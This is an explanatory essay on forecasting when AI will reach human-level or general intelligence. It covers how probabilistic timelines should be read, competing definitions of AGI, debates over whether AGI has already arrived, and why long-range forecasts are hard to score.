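# Forecasting when machines will match or exceed human intelligence, and why the dates are hard to settle

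## What an AI timeline is and what it forecasts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most forecasters try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work, though the exact threshold varies by forecaster. Some forecast a less demanding milestone, such as an AI that can replace AI researchers. Others forecast superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Researchers have predicted dates for these events since the 1950s, and in late 2026 well-informed people still give dates ranging from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond.

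People want a date because many plans depend on one. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a book needs about five years from first plan to real influence, and puts the chance that AI transforms the world within five years at about 1 in 5. Anyone starting a doctorate or founding a research field has to weigh similar odds. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that if each advance in automating AI research makes the next one easier, decades of progress could happen in years, which few institutions could plan around. Ezra Karger, an economist who runs a large forecasting panel on AI, told *The Economist*, in remarks reproduced by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), that good forecasts matter once the plausible outcomes include AI doing an appreciable share of office work or using a tenth of America's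 electricity.

### Reading a timeline

People often state a timeline as a single year, but what they hold is (or ought to be) a spread of probability over many years. Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and an 80% chance by 2100. These figures are cumulative, so the 50% already contains the 10%. Subtracting each from the next shows where the probability lies:

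| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 2.5 points |
| 2031–2045 | 40% | 2.7 points |
| 2046–2100 | 30% | 0.5 points |
| After 2100, or never | 20% | – |

The median date, here 2045, is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. The forecaster gives only about a 3% chance that it arrives in 2045 itself, so the median isn't a prediction that AGI will come that year. The same forecaster can, without contradiction, warn that AGI might arrive within four years and say that it probably won't. Ord thinks much of the public dispute over timelines comes from people emphasizing one of these statements over the other. People who worry about AI talk about the next few years because the stakes are high then, while more cautious people point to later years because AGI is more likely to arrive then, and on Ord's own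 forecast both are right.

The bottom row of the table needs explaining. Let *T* be the year in which AGI arrives and *F*(*t*) the probability that *T* is no later than year *t*. The invented forecast gives three points on the curve: *F*(2030) = 0.10, *F*(2045) = 0.50 and *F*(2100) = 0.80. The curve never falls, but it need not reach 1. If the forecaster gives an 8% chance that AGI never comes, the curve levels off at 0.92. Even a forecaster who thinks AGI is possible might allow for this, because a catastrophe unrelated to AI might end the research, or governments might ban it indefinitely.

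The possibility that AGI never arrives also affects which summary numbers make sense. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note on the casual use of the phrase, concludes that most people probably mean the median arrival time rather than the average. "Never" has no year to put into an average, and if it is counted as infinitely late, even a 1% chance of it makes the average infinite. The median stays finite as long as "never" has less than half the probability. A forecaster can also average over only the futures in which AGI arrives, but then the listener needs to know about that condition.

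A real forecast shows how much the condition can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which is the panel that Karger runs. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Supposing that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The year 2050 is the one that travels, but it applies only inside the 80%. Multiplying through gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the year with an even chance overall is nearer 2057. (This is rough, since medians from two separate questions don't strictly multiply.)

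Some people instead mean the mode, the single most likely year. Most timelines peak fairly soon and have a long right tail, so the mode is earlier than the median. Ord's example is a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, held earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Reporting that median as "four years" would be correct but would mislead nearly everyone who heard it. Ord remarks that academics may intend a named year as a median, while most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

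A forecast also changes simply because time passes. Suppose 2030 passes without AGI and the invented forecaster learns nothing else relevant. The 10% assigned to the years up to 2030 drops out, and the remaining 90% is rescaled to total 100%. The chance of AGI by 2045 becomes 40/90, or about 44%, and the median moves from 2045 to roughly 2054 (if the probability between 2045 and 2100 is spread evenly). So a forecaster who moves a date back isn't necessarily admitting an error, though whether the first forecast was good is a separate and harder question.

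### Capability, use and social effect

Two people can give very different dates for "AGI" because one is asking when somebody will build it and the other is asking when it will change the economy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, separate three events that ordinary talk runs together:

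- A capability exists once some system has it, perhaps only inside the company that built the system.
- It is in use once companies and the public have it in widely used products or everyday work.
- It has begun to change society once the effects show up at scale in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

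Forecasters also have to estimate how long the gaps last. When American factories took up electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption, as Sarma and colleagues recount. That delay is the usual argument for expecting a long wait. AI could spread faster because software is distributed over existing networks, whereas electrification required factories to be rebuilt. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help people adopt it.

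Some forecasting questions combine these events. LEAP's definition of AGI, for example, requires a commercially available system that costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour. If a laboratory built a machine with all the required abilities but kept it for internal work, the LEAP date would not have arrived. Other questions keep the events separate. "When will self-driving cars account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips?", also from LEAP, is plainly about use. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) treats the third event on its own, and surveys economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about it.

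Forecasts of what machines will be able to do can also be mistaken for forecasts of when they will be used. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports AI researchers' answers to two similar questions in 2023. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which doesn't support Sarma and colleagues' explanation that the FAOL date is later because FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, though the wording may be responsible.

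Which of the three dates matters depends on the decision. Someone guarding against AI-assisted cyberattacks needs the date when the capability first exists, because a single copy in the wrong hands could do harm. A ministry planning for job losses can watch employment figures and will usually have more warning.

### What forecasters have to go on

Forecasters draw on four kinds of evidence. The first is the track record of past predictions, which is poor. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. The second is analogy, in which forecasters compare AGI with other ambitious goals and look at how long those took. Open Philanthropy used comparable cases to estimate how much time, computing power and research effort AGI might need. The third is trends in something measurable, such as the computing power used in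 training or the length of task an AI can finish, which forecasters extend to a level that seems to match human ability. The fourth is expert judgment, collected through surveys and forecasting platforms from AI researchers or from people with good records on short-range questions.

Several of these methods have produced earlier dates in recent years, and Sarma and colleagues think that agreement across independent methods strengthens the evidence. It may do so a little, but the researchers who answer surveys have seen the trend charts that other forecasters draw, so the methods are much less independent than they look.

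### AI in late 2026 and the distance between forecasts

The strongest AI systems now work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the system writes and runs code, operates other software and keeps going for hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, measures these systems on tasks that it has timed skilled people doing. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that bear on AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. In May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already finish software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, with 80% success. Those tasks have checkable answers, and AI does less well on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue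 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI also looks less capable in everyday work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares projections from METR's measurements with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the projected task lengths 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. Even so, AI already appears to be speeding up its own development. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration.

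That last estimate led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to revise their forecast sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, there will be AI that a company would rather rely on than any human research staff. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The LEAP experts' conditional median is later, at 2050. Both medians predate the autumn's evidence, which matters because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found nearly all of them too slow, except mainly those by company leaders.

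Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all of LEAP's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts comes from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty, so even a perfect consensus would leave a wide range of years. The dates also don't all refer to the same event, since the Metaculus definition of AGI requires robotic skills and LEAP's excludes physical work.

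## What counts as matching human intelligence

Anyone who puts a date on human-level AI has to decide which humans it must match, at which tasks, and whether its price matters. The best-known definitions differ so much on these points that a machine could have met one of them years ago and still be decades from meeting another.

### The main thresholds

The oldest threshold is the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell. The judge may ask about anything, so the test covers a wide range of knowledge, but only what shows up in conversation. A machine could pass and still be unable to finish a week's work. In an article for the University of California, Johnson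 reports that judges in a March 2025 experiment took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people.

HLMI, the threshold Grace and colleagues used in their survey of AI researchers, is far stricter. It requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents could ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The definition doesn't specify whether "human workers" means average workers or the best ones. Sarma and colleagues recount that an older survey used the same name for a much lower threshold, which required machines to do most jobs as well as an ordinary person. FAOL applies the newer HLMI standard to occupations instead of tasks.

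The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP definition is more precise. An AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also meet conditions on price and availability. Fixing the standard at 2025 matters because professionals who use AI may improve. However, a footnote in the institute's write-up describes the threshold as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasts". This wording sets a higher standard of performance and is vaguer about how many tasks count.

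Metaculus avoids some of these judgement calls by using a fixed set of tests. For its main AGI question, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a detailed model car from instructions, and reach set scores on a broad knowledge exam and a programming exam. Outsiders can check each result, but the four tests cover little of what people do at work. Sarma and colleagues think that forecasting platforms have to narrow the target this way to make it checkable, and that this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

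Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, Levels of AGI, defines several levels rather than a single threshold. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, it separates how well a system performs (depth) from how many kinds of task it can do (breadth). An "emerging" AGI is roughly comparable to an unskilled person. A "competent" one outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them. Autonomy has its own scale. These levels allow a more specific debate than whether or not a system is AGI, although "a wide range" is still open to interpretation.

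*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and at least the same skill in each. It divides these into ten abilities, drawn from the psychological theory behind most modern intelligence tests, and weights each at 10%. A score of 100% means AGI. The test leaves out motor skills and specialised job knowledge, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system could do any particular job.

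| Threshold | Human standard | Breadth | Physical work | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | A person in conversation | Any topic, by text | No | None |
| HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Yes | Below human cost |
| FAOL | Human workers | Every occupation | Yes | Below human cost |
| LEAP's AGI | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Five times human cost |
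| Metaculus's AGI | Fixed pass marks | Four tests | One assembly task | None |
| "Competent" AGI | Half of skilled adults | A wide range of tasks | No | None |
| AGI score of 100% | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | No | None |

### Uneven ability

These differences would matter less if machines improved evenly across tasks. With human level set at 100 in each of ten families of tasks, a hypothetical system could score 120 in nine and 20 in the tenth.

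| Test | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of at least 100 | 110 | Yes |
| Human level in at least 90% of families | 9 of 10 | Yes |
| Human level in every family | 9 of 10 | No |

Suppose the weak score doubles every five years. It needs to grow fivefold, which takes about 2.3 doublings, or nearly 12 years. Two forecasters who agree on everything about this system, including how fast it will improve, could therefore date human-level AI nearly 12 years apart if they define it differently.

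The LEAP rule is stricter than the middle row of the table suggests, because its 90% threshold applies within each occupation. If the weak family makes up a fifth of an editor's work, the system fails for editors and so fails the whole test. An "every task" rule is stricter still. It is met only when the system can do the last task on the list, so adding a task can delay that date but not bring it forward.

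Real systems are uneven too. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, an overall score of 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4. GPT-5 earned all 10 points for mathematics and all 10 for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Those scores are over a year old, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since, but they show that an overall score can hide large gaps between abilities.

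*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against using a plain average because, in people, a severe deficit in one area usually impairs everything else. It recalculates the total with an exponent, *p*, that controls how heavily weak scores count. The standard method is to raise each score to the power *p*, average the results and take the *p*th root. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and the invented system gets 110. At *p* = −1 the system gets 80 and fails. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its total zero at any *p* of zero or below. Measurement can't settle which exponent is right, because that depends on how far strength in one area should make up for weakness in another.

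### Why HLMI and FAOL came out 69 years apart

Taken literally, the definitions behind the 2047 and 2116 medians imply that FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and FAOL requires only that suitable machines *could* be built. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should therefore give FAOL at least the same chance by then. Yet Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so an odd sample in one year can't explain it.

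Part of the most likely explanation is what respondents had in mind when they answered. Before the FAOL question, they gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and date that too, so they had a specific hard case in mind when they reached FAOL. The HLMI question had no such preamble, and it's easy to read "every task" as "tasks in general". If so, the FAOL group dated the slowest job to automate, while the HLMI group dated something closer to a typical task.

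Another result from the survey fits this reading, though none of the evidence proves it. Researchers estimated how far their own areas had come toward human-level performance, and the median projection from those estimates was that an area would reach it in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues also mention that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Expecting disruption could push respondents' FAOL dates later, but they would have to expect an implausible amount of it to explain the gap between the two forecasts. Suppose they gave FAOL an 80% chance by 2116 without disruption. To lower that to 50%, they would have to expect disruption to prevent FAOL in three of every eight futures where it would otherwise have arrived by then.

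People who quote only 2047, or only 2116, as the date researchers expect for human-level AI are therefore reporting just one of the survey's two inconsistent answers. Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, since 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, but the survey's combined results are inconsistent.

### Whether AGI already exists

By some definitions, AGI already exists. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, already have general intelligence.

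Their best argument, as Johnson reports it, is that we should judge machines by the standard we apply to people. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they can do across many subjects. We don't require them to be perfect, master every field or make revolutionary discoveries, and no individual could do all of that. We don't require full use of a body either; Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. People also have false memories, so making things up shouldn't disqualify models. The four academics sort the evidence into three tiers: competent conversation, then expert work such as gold-medal olympiad performance and doctoral-level problems in several fields, then scientific breakthroughs. They think leading models have met the first two, and few people ever meet the third.

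Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Psychologists once trained pigeons to sort photographs by whether they contained people. The pigeons then sorted new photographs correctly, but that didn't show they could reason abstractly. In a more recent comparison, people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models tended to answer confidently.

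This objection is stronger than it may look. An exam result reveals a lot about a person because people who pass hard exams usually have many other abilities. That link might not hold for a machine, in which case the same result is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues can answer that LLMs have now shown a great many abilities directly, so their argument depends less on the link. The remaining question is how well the models cope with unfamiliar situations, which researchers can investigate without settling what intelligence is.

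Two other replies criticise the concepts. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, a theory of mind on which the right behaviour is enough. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the academics move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of existing techniques, sometimes applied to obscure problems. That argument became much weaker in September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Their objection about reliability holds up better, because a mathematician can check a proof and discard the failed attempts, whereas a wrong medical judgement may do harm before anyone notices.

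That same month, executives joined philosophers in making the claim. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same, as a personal view. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. It also argues that abilities spread across several systems don't show that any one of them is general. For example, a more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it.

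It can also be unclear what counts as the "one system". The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra at its highest effort setting scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The same model scored 98.6% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between requests. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) concludes that evaluators should measure the model, memory, tools and permissions together. HLMI's phrase "unaided machines" rules out human help but doesn't specify how much software may surround the model.

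Much of the dispute arises because the term AGI combines generality with level of ability. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas considers the two separate, Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. If generality is enough, AGI arrived several years ago. If AGI must also match a well-educated adult in every basic ability, the published scores of 2025 models rule them out, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, instead wants a system that learns far more from far less reading.

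The definition of AGI once had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, an October 2025 agreement between the companies required an expert panel to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Six months later, the companies stopped tying their terms to AGI. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's revenue payments now run until 2030 and Microsoft's licence until 2032, whether or not AGI arrives first.

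### Does the bar keep moving?

People who think AGI is here often complain that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that once machines acquire an ability that seemed uniquely human, people start to see it as merely mechanical. People treated chess as a test of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then gave it much less weight. GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test barely made the news, according to Scientific American.

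Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Gary Marcus in particular of raising the bar for AGI. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but when he answered Huang he used ten different tasks from a bet, and Forrester thinks several of them look more like superintelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that some people have also lowered the bar. In their account, AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and these people have weakened it to mean good benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work.

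The sceptics' usual defence is that the old tests were poor proxies for intelligence. Chess looked like a test of general intelligence because people seemed to need a good deal of thought to play it well. Deep Blue played it well by searching through moves at enormous speed, and it couldn't do much else. Someone who then stops treating chess as a sign of general intelligence is responding to new evidence about what chess requires. The same goes for benchmarks that developers can train for directly.

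This defence is suspicious unless people knew the test's limits before a machine passed it. ARC-AGI-3 is a good case to check because it went from hard to solved so fast. The foundation announced it on March 25, 2026. ARC Prize's results list OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in early July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in early September. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The foundation still declined to call it AGI, but it didn't change its standard to do so, because it had warned at launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't be proof. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the test's games are much simpler and more closed than the real world.

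But if failing a test shows that a system isn't AGI and passing it shows nothing definite, sceptics can go on designing tests forever. They should say what would persuade them. Marcus did this with his list when he and Miles Brundage agreed that success on at least eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* suggests another approach, in which a judge sets tasks that the system hasn't seen in advance. That makes it harder to train for the test, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as a pass.

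### What survives an agreed definition

Wording alone can move a date by decades, but it doesn't explain all of the disagreement over timelines. About half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from differences between experts answering the same question.

The clearest example has nothing to do with defining intelligence. In a 2025 survey, LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. As Sarma and colleagues report, a quarter of the experts put it at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower. It would be hard to find a target with less room for argument about what it means. (Navier–Stokes is on the list, and OpenAI published its proof about 14 years before the deadline.)

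Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. They note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different views. Their work is a synthesis with no new data, so this observation carries less weight than the survey results, but it agrees with them.

They think the central dispute is whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up current methods with more computing power and data. Those who expect scaling to work point out that performance has improved predictably over several orders of magnitude of computing power, and they see no reason for that to stop. The doubters range from people who expect a few targeted innovations to fill the gap to people who think LLMs are the wrong kind of system. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, holds the latter view and argues that LLMs lack the internal models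 of the world that planning requires. Two people who accept LEAP's definition of AGI could still forecast its arrival decades apart because they disagree about whether scaling is enough.

Two forecasters can test how much of their dispute is about definitions by each giving a date under the other's definition. If each new date matches the other forecaster's original date, they disagreed only about the definition. Any remaining gap is a disagreement about what AI will be able to do, and only that part can be settled by watching what happens.

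## Why a long-range forecast is hard to test

Disputes about when AGI will arrive are hard to settle by waiting. AGI can arrive only once, perhaps decades after the forecast, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecaster reasoned well.

### What would count against a forecast

Nobody can test a forecast that rules nothing out. No observation could refute "AGI will arrive eventually", because there is always more time. A single AGI would refute "AGI will never arrive", but no amount of waiting would confirm it. Adding a date helps if everyone agrees on what to look for when the date comes.

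Old forecasts are often too vague to check. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser for Open Philanthropy, collects examples. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would advance "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks how many services count as "many", and whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count as "high-IQ". By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

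A reader can sometimes extract a testable claim from a vague one. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, try this with an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who held that AI is impossible because a machine could never recognise the truth of a certain kind of logical sentence about itself. The argument puts no limit on what a machine could do in practice, so it's unclear what observation would count for or against it. They extract the weaker claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI, which researchers can investigate. A claim extracted this way usually rules out less than the original seemed to, and the person who made the original claim may reject it.

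A forecast stated as a probability is also hard to test, because no single outcome can prove it wrong unless the probability was 0% or 100%. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 has allowed for the possibility that it won't. Probabilities are an honest way to express uncertainty, but testing them requires looking at many forecasts or comparing one forecaster with another.

### One event is too few to measure calibration

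Forecasters usually earn trust by being well calibrated. When a good weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes around 100 separate questions to tell consistent accuracy from lucky guesses. The project was the tournament that identified the first superforecasters. When AGI will arrive is only one question, so the answer can't show on its own whether a forecaster is consistently accurate.

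Asking more questions about the same event doesn't help much. A forecaster can give probabilities for AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2040, but one arrival date settles all three, so they aren't independent tests. Surveying a thousand people doesn't help much either, because one of them will probably name the right year by luck.

A forecaster's record on other subjects is only a partial guide. Sarma and colleagues point out that a person may be well calibrated on precise, short-term questions, such as whether an AI will exceed a given exam score by next year, but badly calibrated on vague, distant ones. They also find no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting should count for more.

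### What a quiet 2030 would show

Suppose forecaster A gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and forecaster B gives it 10%. An observer who can't decide between them can use the outcome as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the prior odds favoring A over B by the probability A gave the outcome divided by the probability B gave it.

| By the end of 2030 | A's probability | B's probability | Shift in the odds | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
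|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 50% | 10% | 5-fold toward A | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| AGI doesn't arrive | 50% | 90% | 1.8-fold toward B | 0.25 | 0.01 |

If an observer initially thinks A and B are equally likely to have the better forecast, non-arrival by 2030 raises B's chance from 50% to only 64%, whereas arrival would raise A's chance to 83%. Non-arrival is weaker evidence because A had also thought it quite likely, while B had thought arrival unlikely. Waiting is even less informative when the two forecasts are closer together. If they were 20% and 10%, non-arrival by 2030 would multiply the odds in favor of the lower forecast by only 1.125.

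The Brier score in the table, a common scoring rule, is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes the true chance is *p* but states *f* should expect a score of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*². This is lowest when *f* = *p*, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

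The Brier score can be misleading for a single event, though. If 2030 passes without the event, B's score of 0.01 looks far better than A's 0.25, yet that outcome was only 1.8 times as likely under B's forecast as under A's. Even if A's 50% was exactly right, B would get the better score half the time.

The logarithmic score, another proper rule, matches the evidence more closely. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If 2030 passes without arrival, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.11, a difference equal to the logarithm of 1.8. If arrival has happened, the difference is the logarithm of 5. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which seems appropriate for a claim of certainty.

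If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, people who gave it a 50% chance of arriving by then will lose some credibility, but not much. People who gave it a 95% chance will lose a great deal, because they left only a 5% chance of this outcome. Someone who gave AGI a 10% chance left 90%, which is 18 times as much.

### "Always twenty years away"

A forecaster can push back the predicted date of AGI indefinitely without making a mistake, so the common joke that AGI is always twenty years away doesn't prove that forecasters have made one.

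If a forecaster gives AGI a 3.5% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't already arrived, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.965 to the power *n*. This falls to one half after about 19.5 years, which is the median forecast. If ten years pass without AGI and the yearly chance is still 3.5%, the median is still about 19.5 years away. The median date therefore moves one year later every year, even though the forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance hasn't changed.

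This forecaster's estimate implies about a 12% chance of sixty years passing without AGI, so such a wait would be unlikely but not strong evidence against it. A rival who had put the yearly chance at 1% would have given the same wait a 55% chance, so the wait favours the rival by a factor of 4.6. That is less than the fivefold shift that A would gain if AGI arrived in 2030.

A more careful forecaster would be unsure of the yearly chance and would lower it as quiet years went by. In the extreme case, the forecaster starts by treating every yearly chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely and learns only from waiting. After *n* quiet years, this forecaster gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) to another *m* quiet years. Setting that to one half gives *m* = *n* + 1. The median remaining wait is therefore always one year longer than the wait so far, and the median date moves two years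 later for every quiet year that passes.

These examples don't excuse everyone who has moved a date. If someone is 90% sure that AGI will arrive within twenty years and it doesn't, they have had a one-in-ten failure. If they make the same forecast twice more and miss both times, the three misses had a one-in-a-thousand chance by their own probabilities, and it's much more likely that something was wrong with the forecasts. How much a missed date counts against a forecaster depends on how confident they were, which people who tell the joke rarely mention and the forecasters rarely wrote down.

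A constant yearly chance is also an odd assumption about a technology, because it implies that decades of research have not shortened the expected wait for AGI. That could be true if AGI depends on one missing insight that someone might have at any time, but if it depends on accumulating computing power, data and engineering knowledge, the yearly chance should rise as they accumulate. Forecasters who hold the second view and keep moving their median date later therefore have more to explain than those who hold the first.

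### A test that works before the event

One way to check a forecaster before AGI arrives is to track the probability they give to its arriving by a fixed date, such as the end of 2040. A coherent forecaster should not expect that probability to rise or fall on average.

A forecaster who says 40% today but confidently expects to say 50% in a year should say 50% now, because whatever justifies that confidence is already available. If *p*ₜ is the probability at time *t*, the expected value of *p*ₜ₊₁ should equal *p*ₜ. The forecaster can still expect the number to change, but not to rise or fall on average. For example, a new training method might have a 30% chance of working, which would raise the forecast to 75%, and a 70% chance of failing, which would lower it to 25%. The weighted average is 40%, so the forecaster should say 40% today.

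Checking a forecast for predictable drift requires a fixed date, because the median in the 3.5% example predictably and properly moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI. Even with a fixed date, an observer has to consider the histories in which AGI arrives early as well as those in which it doesn't. At the end of 2026, a constant 3.5% yearly chance gives AGI a 51% chance of arriving by the end of 2046. After ten years without AGI, that falls to 30%, which looks like predictable drift. But in 2026 the forecaster also gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving during those ten years, which would have raised the probability to 100%. The average of the two possibilities, weighted by their chances, is 0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 30%, or 51%. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, an observer should therefore expect a coherent forecast for a fixed date to fall slowly, unless encouraging news holds it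 up.

A series of forecast revisions is suspicious when each one helps to predict the next. This happens when forecasters react too little to news and then catch up in stages. The recent shift toward earlier AI timelines looks somewhat like this, but a coherent forecaster can also be surprised several times in the same direction.

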